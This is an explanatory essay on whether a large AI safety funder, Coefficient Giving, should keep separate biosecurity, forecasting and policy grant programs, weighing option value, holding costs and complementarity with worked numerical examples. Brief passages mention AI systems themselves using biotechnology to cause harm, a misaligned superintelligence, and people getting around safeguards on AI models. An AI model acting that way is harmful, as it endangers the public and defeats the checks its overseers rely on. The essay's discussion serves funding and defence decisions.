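# Do biosecurity, forecasting and policy expertise make AI safety grantmaking better?

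## How large funders run several grant programs at once

A grant program is a standing team and budget that a philanthropic funder devotes to one cause, such as malaria or farm animal welfare. Funders that give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year usually run several programs at once, each with its own specialists. One example is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It is a major funder of AI safety, the research and institutions that aim to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. It also makes grants in AI policy and in biosecurity, the work of preventing and preparing for biological attacks and severe pandemics. Until March 2026 it had a separate program in forecasting, the practice of putting probabilities on future events and checking them afterwards.

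### What a grantmaker does

A grantmaker, or program officer, first finds candidates for a funder's money, then works out who should receive it and makes the case for the grant. Staff at Coefficient Giving typically identify most grantees directly and only occasionally open a public call for proposals.

Assessment is, or used to be, the longest stage. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists what the staff look for: a believable account of how the project would make a catastrophe less likely, a record of running similar projects, good judgment under uncertainty, awareness of what could go wrong, and a sensible budget. Open Philanthropy's *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* adds how the grant fits in among the other organizations in the field and the quality of the grantee's leadership. Open Philanthropy could take a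 week or less to investigate a small grant or a group the staff already knew, and six to nine months or more to investigate a large or complicated grant. The investigator then wrote up the case, and senior leaders discussed it and decided.

By September 2026, the organization had reduced the approvals needed for a typical grant to one active approval from someone besides the main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In the fastest example it gives, staff approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. The money is for an institute, led by the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman, that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

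Grantmakers also shape the projects they fund. Applicants to the AI governance call who reached the investigation stage could expect to revise their proposal and settle its budget in conversation with the investigator. First grants were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with a larger renewal possible once there was work to judge. Coefficient Giving also encouraged bigger plans from Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its grantmakers then recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that many of the organization's best grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or in effect incubated the grantee.

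Open Philanthropy settled on fairly light follow-up after making a grant, generally an informal phone call about every six months in which staff asked what was and wasn't working. They did this partly to get better at grantmaking. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving also often write down probabilities for how a grant will turn out, to test and refine their judgment.

### Why a field's published knowledge is not enough

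Grantmaking expertise is the knowledge, judgment and contacts that let staff find, assess and shape good grants in a field. Much of it is about particular people and organizations, and much of it is unwritten. Someone could read every paper on respirators and still not know who could run an organization that stockpiles them, or whether $2 million would help that person more than $500,000.

Open Philanthropy once described how the person who decides on a grant generally knows much less than the program officer, who in turn knows much less than the organization asking for money. A good program officer therefore needs to know enough about the field to judge people who know more. This doesn't require being a top scientist, although some staff have been notable scientists. Katharine Collins, a program officer at Coefficient Giving, co-invented the R21 malaria vaccine as a graduate student.

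As an example from AI, Berger describes a "large" gap between a high-quality theoretical paper on how to use AI labor for AI safety and an actual funding plan. Berger wants to hire researchers who can turn such papers into funding plans. Several of the organization's longest-serving AI strategy researchers left in 2025.

Judgment matters more where results are hard to measure. A funder working on lead poisoning can measure the lead in people's blood, but nobody can measure the chance of a bioterrorist catastrophe in a similar way. For causes of that kind, Coefficient Giving (2025) relies less on formal cost-effectiveness estimates and more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another. Most AI safety grants pose the same difficulty. Outsiders also face it when they try to assess how good a program officer in these fields is.

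Coefficient Giving's favorite example is a training program now called MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. In 2019 it was a side project of some students connected with a Stanford group on existential risk, and Coefficient Giving gave it $250,000. When the first cohort under the MATS name began, the program had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. A literature search in 2019 would probably have found little evidence in its favor. But Berger picked the example from among the successes, so it doesn't show how many equally promising side projects failed.

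The expertise also takes time to develop. When the organization hired Lewis Bollard in 2015 to lead its farm animal welfare grantmaking, Bollard was a couple of years out of law school, and the organization said publicly that this might be too little experience. Berger now cites Bollard as a model of what a program officer can become.

### Coefficient Giving and its funds

The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched Coefficient Giving in 2011, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Their fortune has supplied most of the money since. The couple give through a foundation, Good Ventures, but never built a conventional foundation staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a center for the study of philanthropy, that they instead created a separate project with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, so that other donors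 could also use the project's research. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that its staff nevertheless worked mainly for Good Ventures for most of the organization's history.

Moskovitz also has a financial stake in AI. A New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) describes him as one of the earliest investors in the AI company Anthropic. The newspaper expected his holding to be worth billions when the company went public in November 2026.

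When the organization took the name Coefficient Giving, its programs, which had been internal divisions, became funds open to outside donors who care about each cause. A fund has the same kind of team and budget as a program had. By November 2026, Coefficient Giving had 14 funds and had directed over $8 billion through more than 6,000 grants since 2014. It chooses causes based on how large and severe the problem is, how little attention others give it, and how much difference more resources would make.

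Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. It more than tripled its grants for technical AI safety, the scientific side of the field, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It also reports continued growth in a wider category that includes security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations).

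| Area of giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety alone | $46 million | $157 million | no figure yet |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

In its *Request for Proposals* on biosecurity, which closed in May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected the program to direct more than $100 million in the year. By September, the program had directed more than $150 million. The funder also has very large commitments unrelated to AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts the funding promised to the global health grants that GiveWell recommends at $4.5 billion over three years, including $1 billion for 2026.

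The biosecurity grants pay for protective equipment, cleaner air, policy work, training, and safeguards against the misuse of biotechnology and of AI systems that could help someone build a biological weapon. The forecasting grants paid for prediction platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments on questions relevant to the funder's other programs, and projects to get decision-makers to use forecasts. Coefficient Giving still makes some of these grants through other funds. The AI policy grants pay people to develop rules and practices detailed enough for governments and AI companies to adopt, study the law and international agreements these would need, and train others to do this work. The organization made policy grants before it worked on AI policy. Berger used to run its giving on US policy and made early grants to groups campaigning for more housing.

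These teams can be small. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and later led it, saw a "huge benefit" in having one full-time person on a cause, supported by one to three colleagues who knew enough about it to give informed feedback. He expected rapidly diminishing returns from adding more people. Budgets have since grown far larger, and hiring has not kept up. Coefficient Giving now says staff time is the main limit on the impact of its AI and biosecurity work.

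Other large funders also work in several fields. The new OpenAI Foundation works both on making society resilient to AI and on using AI against disease, Berger told Smith, and many of its first areas overlap with Coefficient Giving's. But Coefficient Giving has run all the programs in question and published its reasons for doing so.

### Funding bar, holding cost, option value and complementarity

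A funding bar is the minimum expected good per dollar that a grant needs to win approval. A family insulating its house uses one if it pays only for jobs that will save at least a dollar a year in heating for every ten dollars spent. If the family comes into money, it can lower the bar and pay for jobs it used to refuse. A funder with several programs has to compare their bars. Coefficient Giving has historically worked toward an ideal in which one more dollar would do about the same amount of good in any of its funds. If a dollar would do more good in one fund than another, money should move there. In practice these comparisons are rough because, as already explained, it is hard to measure catastrophes that have not happened.

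A grant program's holding cost is the good its money and staff would do in their best other use, minus the good its own grants do. If a biosecurity program spends $100 million and its grants do nine-tenths as much good as the best alternative use of the same money and staff, its holding cost is a tenth of the good that the alternative would do, not the full $100 million. If its grants do more good than the alternative, the holding cost is negative and the program needs no further defense. Where experienced staff are scarcer than money, most of the holding cost may come from what the staff could be doing instead.

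A program's option value comes from letting the funder expand quickly in that cause if its priorities change. A passport renewed with no trip planned has the same kind of value, because its holder can leave right away if a relative abroad falls ill. The passport would be worth much less if a new one took an hour to get, and a program has much less option value if the funder could rebuild it in a few months.

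Grant programs can be complements without the funder changing its priorities. Two programs are complements when they achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. For example, a cyclist with a punctured tire needs both a puncture kit and a pump to get home. The kit alone leaves the tire flat, and the pump alone allows only a few minutes of riding. Programs can also be substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less valuable, as a second pump adds little to the first.

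### If AI comes first, why keep the other specialists?

Suppose a funder becomes convinced that AI is the most important risk it could work on, and its AI program has more promising projects than its staff can investigate. Why should it keep specialists in other fields, who have spent years learning which biosecurity groups are good, how to run a forecasting tournament, or whom to call in a legislature?

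One reason for a large funder to keep separate biosecurity, forecasting and policy programs alongside AI safety is to keep its options open in case its view of what matters most changes. Karnofsky gave this reason, among others, in 2016. Another is that expertise in these fields helps AI work now, because some AI risks involve biology or depend on disputed predictions or on what governments do. A third view is that the funder should fold these programs into AI, moving their people and money there.

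## The case for keeping programs in case priorities change

Karnofsky argued in 2016 that a large funder should build teams in several causes partly because its opinion about the best cause is likely to change. He had recently changed his own mind on three issues that affected how promising he found different causes. He thought it very possible that in ten years one set of causes would look much stronger than the rest, and that it wouldn't be the set Open Philanthropy favored in 2016. If so, the organization's years of preparation would let it expand its support quickly.

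The capacity he had in mind included program officers whom the leadership trusted to work on their own, what they had learned about their causes, and the growth of the fields themselves, since a funder needs organizations to give to. Building this capacity takes years. In a February 2018 interview, Wiblin and Harris's *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy had spent a couple of years picking its causes. It then scaled up its main programs over several more. Hiring was also slow. Open Philanthropy announced openings for research analysts in February 2018 and had made five hires by December.

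Karnofsky included the lessons that staff carry from one cause to another in a separate list of other benefits, along with morale and recruiting. For example, working in a crowded field can show a funder what kinds of groups a nearly empty field might eventually need. Karnofsky was therefore already suggesting in 2016 that programs help one another, but only as a minor and very general point, and he didn't argue in that essay that knowing about pandemics would help anyone with AI.

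Coefficient Giving's current explainer on the subject still treats option value and shared lessons as separate practical benefits. It puts more weight on the moral argument that a funder should give something to each credible view, because people with different values may have no common scale for comparing causes.

### When Karnofsky thought it made sense to diversify

Karnofsky's case depends on the funder being deeply uncertain which "worldview" is best and facing steeply diminishing returns if it puts all its money behind one. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors a certain kind of giving. For instance, someone who thinks a chicken's suffering matters even a little may rank farm animal welfare above almost everything else, while someone who thinks it doesn't matter at all will think the same grants do no good.

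Deep uncertainty involves a realistic prospect of changing course, as well as doubt about one's best guess. Karnofsky could imagine coming to see any of several worldviews as the best one to act on. Some people, in contrast, have doubts but would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so had a 99% chance of being misguided, because the payoff would be so large if the arguments were right.

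Karnofsky's rough guess was that, because of diminishing returns, ten times as much money in a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder splits $100 million equally among ten causes. Nine of them do 1 unit of good each and the best one does 5, for a total of 14. Putting the whole $100 million into the best cause would do twice 5, or 10. With these figures, concentrating the money does more good only if the best cause is more than nine times as good as each of the others. He accepted that the argument for spreading money fails if one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better.

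Both conditions look weaker for a funder that has already decided AI comes first. Karnofsky thought that diversifying made no sense for someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. He also expected returns in causes like AI risk to fall off sharply above tens of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, and Berger wrote in its March 2026 letter that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across its focus areas. If AI safety has room for far more good grants than it did in 2016, keeping money in the other programs means giving up more good AI safety work than it used to.

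A single worldview can also cover several programs. Biosecurity and AI safety both fit the one that Coefficient Giving calls Global Catastrophic Risk. A funder could be unsure whether to help chickens or protect future generations, yet quite sure that AI is more dangerous than pandemics. Moral uncertainty therefore gives an AI funder a better reason to keep a farm animal welfare program than to keep a biosecurity program, although Karnofsky named biosecurity among the causes in which he wanted capacity. A funder would more likely move from AI to biosecurity because of events, such as a frightening new pathogen or a long stall in AI progress, than because of a change in moral views.

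### How a real option works

Economists formalize this argument in real options theory. A financial call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. A real option is a similar right over something like a factory, mine or research project. *The New Option View of Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) gives a simple introduction to the theory, and *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) works through an example.

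A firm can build a widget factory for $800, and the factory will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average after costs. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the plan is worth $386 today, so being able to decide later is worth $86.

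Pindyck adds that firms get such opportunities from patents and land, and from the managerial resources, knowledge and reputation they build over time. A grant team is an asset of this second kind.

The factory example shows why a firm might delay a new investment, but keeping an existing grant program is more like keeping a mine open. Pindyck describes a model by Avinash Dixit in which firms stay in an industry while losing money, because prices may recover and it would be expensive to leave and come back. A similar model helps explain why many copper mines stayed open in the mid-1980s, when real copper prices were at their lowest since the Great Depression. A funder may likewise be right to keep a program whose grants fall somewhat below its funding bar.

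In the same model, firms are slow to enter an industry, even after prices rise enough to make entry look profitable. So the model gives a funder a much stronger reason to keep existing programs than to start new ones.

### What the option is worth

Three quantities determine the value of keeping a program as an option:

value = p × (G − R)

The option to keep a program is worth p(G − R), where p is the chance that the cause becomes the funder's priority, G is the gain in that case if a team is ready, and R is the gain if the funder has to rebuild one. R is subtracted because a funder that closed its program could still do some good by starting again. If the option is worth more than the holding cost, the funder should keep the program for this reason alone.

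Suppose the holding cost is 3, G is 40 and R is 15, all in the same unit of good done. Being ready is then worth 25 if the switch comes, so the break-even probability is 3 ÷ 25, or 0.12. If p is 0.2, the option is worth 5 and the funder should keep the program. If p is 0.1, it is worth 2.5 and the funder should close it. These numbers are invented, but they show that the decision can depend on whether a funder's chance of changing its mind is 10% or 20%, which few people could say with confidence.

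Under the formula, the program has no value if the switch never happens, even if its specialists help the AI team every week. That help would count toward the joint surplus, which is a separate reason for keeping the specialists.

R can matter as much as p. The figures above would follow if the funder had eight useful years left after the switch, a ready team did 5 units of good a year, and a new team did nothing for the first five years. Five years is a pessimistic guess. If the funder could rebuild in two years, R would rise to 30, being ready would be worth only 10, and the break-even probability would rise from 0.12 to 0.3.

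Coefficient Giving probably hires faster now than it did in 2018. In March 2026 it aimed to add about 70 staff during the year, and its biosecurity giving has more than doubled since 2025. But it expanded biosecurity from an existing team, as we would expect from Karnofsky's argument, so the growth doesn't show how fast it could build a program from nothing. A program can also lose capacity while it is still running. After several of Coefficient Giving's AI strategy researchers left in 2025, Berger described rebuilding an AI research team as a potential priority for 2026.

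The small teams that Karnofsky favored in 2016, built around one full-time person per cause, would be a cheap way to keep programs in case priorities change, but grantees and good staff may want more commitment. In its January 2018 update on choosing causes, Open Philanthropy estimated that in some policy causes a funder might need to spend about $20 million a year to be a major enough player to attract top people, though it thought a smaller budget would be enough in other causes. It expected to set aside at least $50 million a year each for policy causes and scientific research, partly to keep this kind of capacity.

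Even $50 million is well below what Coefficient Giving's biosecurity program has directed in 2026. Once a team is large enough to keep its people, contacts and judgment, further grants add little option value, so they have to be good grants in their own right.

### An argument that fits every cause

The argument for keeping programs in case priorities change applies to any cause, not just biosecurity and forecasting. When Open Philanthropy was choosing its causes, its staff looked into asteroids and geomagnetic storms as well as pandemics, and a funder could use the same argument to defend a standing program in any of these. Because the argument supports every possible program, a funder can't use it to decide which ones to keep.

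Business scholars have had a similar dispute. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that an option limits losses only because its holder can abandon it. A financial option has an expiry date and a market price that the holder can't influence. A project inside a firm often has neither. Nobody can prove that the project will never succeed, since it might with more time or in another market, and the firm keeps paying for it in the meantime. The managers who run it also tend to see more promise in it than the executives who compare it with other projects.

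A grant program has the same weakness. No evidence could show that biosecurity will never become the top priority, and the people who know most about biosecurity have jobs that depend on the program. One remedy is for the funder to write down in advance when it will review the program and what would lead it to close the program. Adner and Levinthal warn that strict rules of this kind may lead a firm to drop a project just as it turns up something valuable that nobody was looking for.

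McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow's reply in the same issue of the journal, *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, objects that rigid exit rules ignore what a firm learns along the way. In their view, an investment has option value if it creates future choices or gives preferential access to later opportunities. A biosecurity team does well by this standard, since its contacts would lead the funder to people and projects that a newcomer wouldn't hear about.

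But nearly any competent team would do well by this standard. McGrath and colleagues themselves quote the finance scholar Stewart Myers, who found it hard to think of an investment project without important real options. They are probably right that an option can exist without strict exit rules. The option may still not be worth its holding cost, and a funder without exit rules needs some other way to notice when it isn't.

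Karnofsky could best reply that p and G − R differ between causes, so a funder can use them to rank its programs. In the 2018 interview, he said that if someone told him humanity would be wiped out within 50 years, a major pandemic would be one of his top guesses for how. A funder who agrees should assign a higher p to biosecurity than to asteroids. It is harder to imagine news that would make forecasting a funder's top cause.

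### How likely is a change of priorities?

To rank programs this way, a funder has to estimate p, but funders rarely publish an estimate. Karnofsky's "very possible" could mean 10% or 50%. Coefficient Giving writes in its explainer that its views have evolved significantly over the last decade, but it gives no probability of another change. The nearest thing to a number is in the 2018 update, where Karnofsky put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today would imply. That is close to the break-even figure of 0.12. However, such a change would have moved money toward preventing catastrophes, including those from AI, so his estimate is weak evidence about the chance of moving away from AI.

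The organization's known changes of mind have mostly been toward taking AI more seriously. By 2018 Karnofsky had raised his estimate of the importance of AI risk. Berger, who spent years on global health and US policy, was at first skeptical that AI work was as important or tractable as colleagues believed. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow, but he now regards continued fast progress as the default.

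These changes are evidence that a large funder's views shift. They are also the best evidence that building capacity early is useful. Open Philanthropy began its AI safety grants in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT launched, so it had a team and a network of grantees when the subject became urgent. But after a funder has moved toward AI for ten years, there is little reason to expect it to make biosecurity its first priority.

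One answer is that priorities can change even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Berger expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy. If other donors fund the best AI safety projects, Coefficient Giving's next dollar will do less good there, and biosecurity could become a better use of the money even if AI remains the bigger danger. New donors might also have different priorities. Karnofsky counted it as a long-term benefit of capacity that a funder with teams in several causes can help donors whose best guesses differ from its own. Both possibilities raise p, and both seem more likely now that Coefficient Giving advises outside donors and much of the new wealth comes from AI.

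Specialists may also help a funder notice that it should switch. In another version of Pindyck's widget example, the firm can build the factory only this year, for $1,200. The factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building it without further research is a mistake. But if the firm can find out for $50 whether the price will rise, it should do so and build only if the price will rise.

Biosecurity staff do a similar job when they follow their field closely enough to recognize a new danger. If a funder without such staff had only an even chance of recognizing the danger in time, closing the program would reduce its expected gain after a change that called for a switch from 15 to 7.5. Being ready would then be worth 32.5, and the break-even probability would fall to about 0.09. But specialists can overrate their own subject, and an AI-focused funder could get much of the warning more cheaply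 by paying outside experts to report changes.

### If powerful AI arrives soon

Short AI timelines are forecasts that AI systems able to do most human work will arrive within a few years. Berger wrote in March 2026 that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than Berger had, and that the organization's leaders were paying more attention to the possibility that such systems would arrive soon. Claire Zabel, a senior staff member, was building a team to prepare for it.

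With less time left, a funder has fewer chances to change course, so p falls. Karnofsky said in 2018 that settling how much money each cause should get might take decades, and a funder that expects transformative AI by 2030 doesn't have that long. But if the funder does change course late, a new team may not be ready until after the important decisions have been made.

The balance between these effects depends on whether a ready team could do less good when it has less time. The table keeps the holding cost at 3 and the rebuilding time at five years. It also assumes that halving the time available halves the chance of a switch.

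| Time left after the switch | G | R | G − R | Break-even p | Assumed p | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight years | 40 | 15 | 25 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Four years, same good per year | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Four years, same total good | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 4 |

In both four-year cases, a rebuilt team comes too late to do anything. Keeping the program is no longer worth the cost if each year of work is only as valuable as before, but it is if the same total stakes are concentrated in half the time. Biosecurity might be closer to the second case, because if AI made biological weapons easier to build for a few years, defenses would matter most in those years.

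Keeping the programs would also take up grantmakers' time for fewer years, but each year of that time would be worth more to the AI program.

AI could also make rebuilding a program faster. Coefficient Giving's staff have begun to use AI tools for grant write-ups and cost-effectiveness calculations. If such tools come to do most of the work of learning a field and investigating grants, a funder could enter a new cause in months, and keeping a team in reserve would be worth much less. Trust between the funder and the people it needs to consult would then probably take the longest to rebuild.

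## The case that the expertise already pays off in AI risk work

Specialists in other fields could use their knowledge to improve a funder's AI grants now, even if the funder keeps its current priorities. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* (2026), which introduces a training program for biosecurity researchers, takes roughly this view of biodefense and doesn't treat it as "a separate bet from AI safety".

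One danger of AI is that someone will use a model to build a biological weapon. Coefficient Giving (2026) also worries that AI systems may themselves use biotechnology to cause harm. To choose good grants against these dangers, a funder needs to know which laboratory steps most people fail at when they try to make a pathogen, how soon AI models could help with those steps, and who could make AI companies add safeguards. Someone who knows only machine learning probably can't answer any of these questions alone.

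Forecasting and policy expertise is also useful for AI grants that have nothing to do with biology. Nearly every AI safety grant depends on a guess about how fast AI will improve, and a new safety technique does little good if no company uses it. On this view, a funder that dismissed its specialists in other fields would immediately make worse AI grants, whether or not its priorities later changed.

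### How specialists could improve AI grants

Specialists can help judge proposals. Suppose a group asks for $1 million to test whether AI models could help someone make a dangerous virus. An AI grantmaker can check whether the group knows how to test models. A biologist can check whether the questions cover what goes wrong in a laboratory or only facts that anyone could find in a textbook. Without the biologist, the funder might pay for the test and learn little about the danger.

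Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team already judges proposals of this kind. In its 2026 call, it gave priority to tests credible enough to "unambiguously prompt action" if a model does dangerously well. It suggested testing whether AI can help experts make new pathogens, since recent studies had looked at novices. It was also interested in whether a shortage of particular biological data limits dangerous AI models, or whether developers could make up for it with more computing power. To assess a proposal on that question, the funder needs people who understand both the data and the models.

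Specialists can also find and support groups that produce evidence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing catastrophic pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy's AI program gave SecureBio $37,000 to find out how well a group of experts does on the test (Open Philanthropy, *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025). Virologists can consult one another, so an AI model that outscores a virologist working alone might still do worse than a team. This kind of evidence helps an AI program decide how much to spend on biological misuse compared with other dangers. Forecasting studies could also help by estimating how much a safeguard would lower the risk.

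A third benefit is contacts. An AI researcher who needs six virologists to write test questions may not know any, but a biosecurity program officer may have funded several. Policy staff could likewise introduce AI researchers to people in government, including graduates of policy fellowships. The teams can also pass projects to each other. Coefficient Giving told applicants to its biosecurity call that it might redirect them to another team's program if they fit better there. More generally, Karnofsky said in 2016 that program officers from fields with different cultures can learn from one another's styles and approaches.

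Finally, some remedies serve both fields. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which makes it harder to build a weapon whether the customer is a terrorist or an AI agent. A good respirator protects its wearer from an engineered virus no matter who designed it. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity work, discussed a plan based on such defenses in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. The plan combines protective equipment, buildings with cleaner air, ways to detect unfamiliar pathogens, and medical treatments that scientists can develop quickly. His team thinks it could reduce the worst biological risks by at least half.

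The team made that estimate about its own plan, which would help with only some of the dangers from AI. The organizers quoted in *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* accept that a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people, with harmful goals) could make biodefense irrelevant. They expect biodefense to matter most during a period of perhaps 3 to 15 years when AI makes attacks easier but society hasn't yet built adequate defenses.

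### When two programs are worth more together

All these examples involve biosecurity or policy work that is useful for AI safety, but two programs can both be useful without making each other more useful.

Economists have long studied a similar question about businesses. In John Panzar and Robert Willig's terms, a firm has economies of scope if it can make two products for less than two separate firms would spend making one each. Panzar and Willig showed that such savings imply a shared input, as Koh and Raval (2025) explain in *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*. The input might be a machine, a management team, or knowledge useful for both products.

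Saving money this way is different from making better AI grants. If a funder's AI and malaria programs share an accountant, the funder saves a salary but hasn't used its knowledge of malaria to improve an AI grant. Chavas and Kim's *Measurement and Sources of Economies of Scope* separates complementarity from three other sources of economies of scope, one of which is operating on a larger scale.

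The savings may also be small. Koh and Raval studied several hundred large American manufacturers in the 1970s. For the average line of business that shared management and marketing with others, the firm's shared spending on them was 3.7 times the line's own spending. Yet they estimated that halving all the shared inputs would lower a firm's revenue by only 3.4% on average. Grantmakers are very different from manufacturers, but the result suggests that how much an organization spends on something shared may be a poor guide to its value.

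A better measure for a funder is the good that its programs do. The joint surplus of two programs is the value of having both, minus the value of each alone:

joint surplus = V(both) − V(AI alone) − V(other alone)

Suppose an AI program alone would do 100 units of good, a biosecurity program alone would do 20, and the two together would do 128. Each program has the same budget and staff whether or not the other exists. The joint surplus is 128 − 100 − 20 = 8, which is positive, so the programs are complements. If the two together would do only 115 units, the joint surplus would be −5 and they would be substitutes.

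This is a simple case of a more general definition. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call activities complements if doing more of some of them raises the return to doing more of the others. They write the condition as follows:

f(x) − f(x ∧ y) ≤ f(x ∨ y) − f(y)

Let x mean running only the AI program and y mean running only the biosecurity program. Then x ∧ y means running neither, x ∨ y means running both, and f is the good done. The left side is what the AI program adds when there is no biosecurity program, and the right side is what it adds when there is one. In the example these are 100 and 108. If running neither program does no good, the condition is the same as requiring that the joint surplus not be negative. (Milgrom and Roberts count a surplus of exactly zero as complementary, which makes no practical difference here.)

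The definition is symmetric. The AI program adds 8 more units when the biosecurity program exists, and the biosecurity program adds 8 more (28 instead of 20) when the AI program exists. This is true even if all the advice goes one way. Biologists who improve AI grants and get nothing in return still create a joint surplus, because without an AI program there would be no AI grants to improve.

The total has to account for the work the biologists leave undone while they advise the AI team. The 128 might be 112 units from AI grants, which improved with their advice, and 16 from biosecurity grants, which got slightly worse because the biologists had less time for them.

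A funder can then compare the joint surplus with the holding cost. If the biosecurity program's money and staff would do 25 units of good in AI safety, compared with the 20 its own grants do, the holding cost is 5, and a joint surplus of 8 exceeds it. If they would do 30, the holding cost is 10, which is more than the surplus.

Shared remedies are also weaker evidence of complementarity than they first appear, because the joint surplus excludes what either program would achieve alone. A stockpile of respirators protects people from a virus designed with AI, but it would do so even if the funder had no AI program, so its benefit belongs in the 20 units that biosecurity achieves alone. The stockpile is a good reason to value the biosecurity program highly, and it lowers the holding cost, but it adds to the joint surplus only if AI work makes it more useful. For example, the AI team might warn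 of a new danger early enough for the biosecurity team to buy the right equipment.

A funder with two programs never sees what each would have done alone, so nobody can observe all the values in the formula. Researchers who study companies deal with this problem by comparing many of them. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Ennen and Richter, 2009) reviewed 73 such studies. The 44 that looked for complementarity among a few separate elements, such as two management practices, had mixed results. The other 29 looked at whole systems of practices, and nearly all found that organizations with the complete system did better.

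The review gives some support for keeping specialists, because resources such as knowledge were more likely than practices or policies to be complements. But almost all the studies compared companies at a single point in time, so they can't rule out that some companies adopted whole systems because they were already successful. Only one study looked outside business, at local authorities in Israel.

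The findings about whole systems fit Milgrom and Roberts's explanation of why companies abroad often failed when they copied a single Japanese management practice. They argued that the practice had worked in Japan because other practices supported it. A funder could make the same mistake by employing a virologist but consulting her only after the AI team has decided on a grant. Employing her would then do little for AI safety, even though she has the knowledge the team needs.

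### Related work can be a substitute

Two programs may work on the same threat and still be substitutes. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophic biological attack in which the attacker uses AI, and that either safeguards on AI models or a stockpile of respirators would alone halve the risk to 0.5%. If the funder pays for both, and they work independently, the risk halves twice, to 0.25%. The second program then removes only half as much risk as it would have alone.

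Each defense alone cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but both together cut it by only 0.75 points, so their joint surplus is 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25 points. In general, if two independent defenses reduce a risk r by fractions a and b, their joint surplus is −abr. More effective defenses overlap more, because the respirators can't prevent a death that the safeguards have already prevented.

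Funding both may still be well worth the money, because the respirators remove another 0.25 points of risk after the safeguards are in place. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* makes a good case for biodefense as a hedge. It argues that prevention has to succeed every time, while an attacker may need to succeed only once, and that people can get around the safeguards on AI models or use models that anyone can download and modify. But this hedge is most valuable when AI safeguards fail. If the safeguards improved, respirators would prevent fewer deaths from AI-assisted attacks, so the stronger the argument for respirators as a hedge, the further respirators and safeguards are from being complements.

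Together, a test and a rule requiring action on its result can reduce risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a virology test might show when an AI model has become dangerous, and a rule might require a company to add strong safeguards before releasing such a model. Without the rule, the test might cut the 1% risk by only 0.05 percentage points, because only a few careful companies would act on the result. Without a good test, the rule might also cut it by only 0.05 points, because companies and officials would argue about which models it covers. With both in place, the cut might be 0.4 points, for a joint surplus of 0.3.

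This is probably the best example for people who want to keep several kinds of specialist. A biologist knows what to put in the test, a forecaster can estimate how much the safeguards would lower the risk, and a policy expert knows what kind of rule a government or company would adopt. It also explains why Coefficient Giving asks whether a test would prompt action, because an accurate test is worth much less if the people who could act on it are free to dismiss it.

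Defenses can also be complements, if one gives another time to work. A vaccine that takes six months to develop does little good if most people catch the virus in the first two. One argument for the cheaper measures in the interview with 80,000 Hours is that they could give more expensive ones time to work. Respirators and rapid vaccines may therefore be complements, even though respirators and AI safeguards are substitutes. But respirators and vaccines both belong to biosecurity, so this makes the biosecurity program better without making it more of a complement to the AI program.

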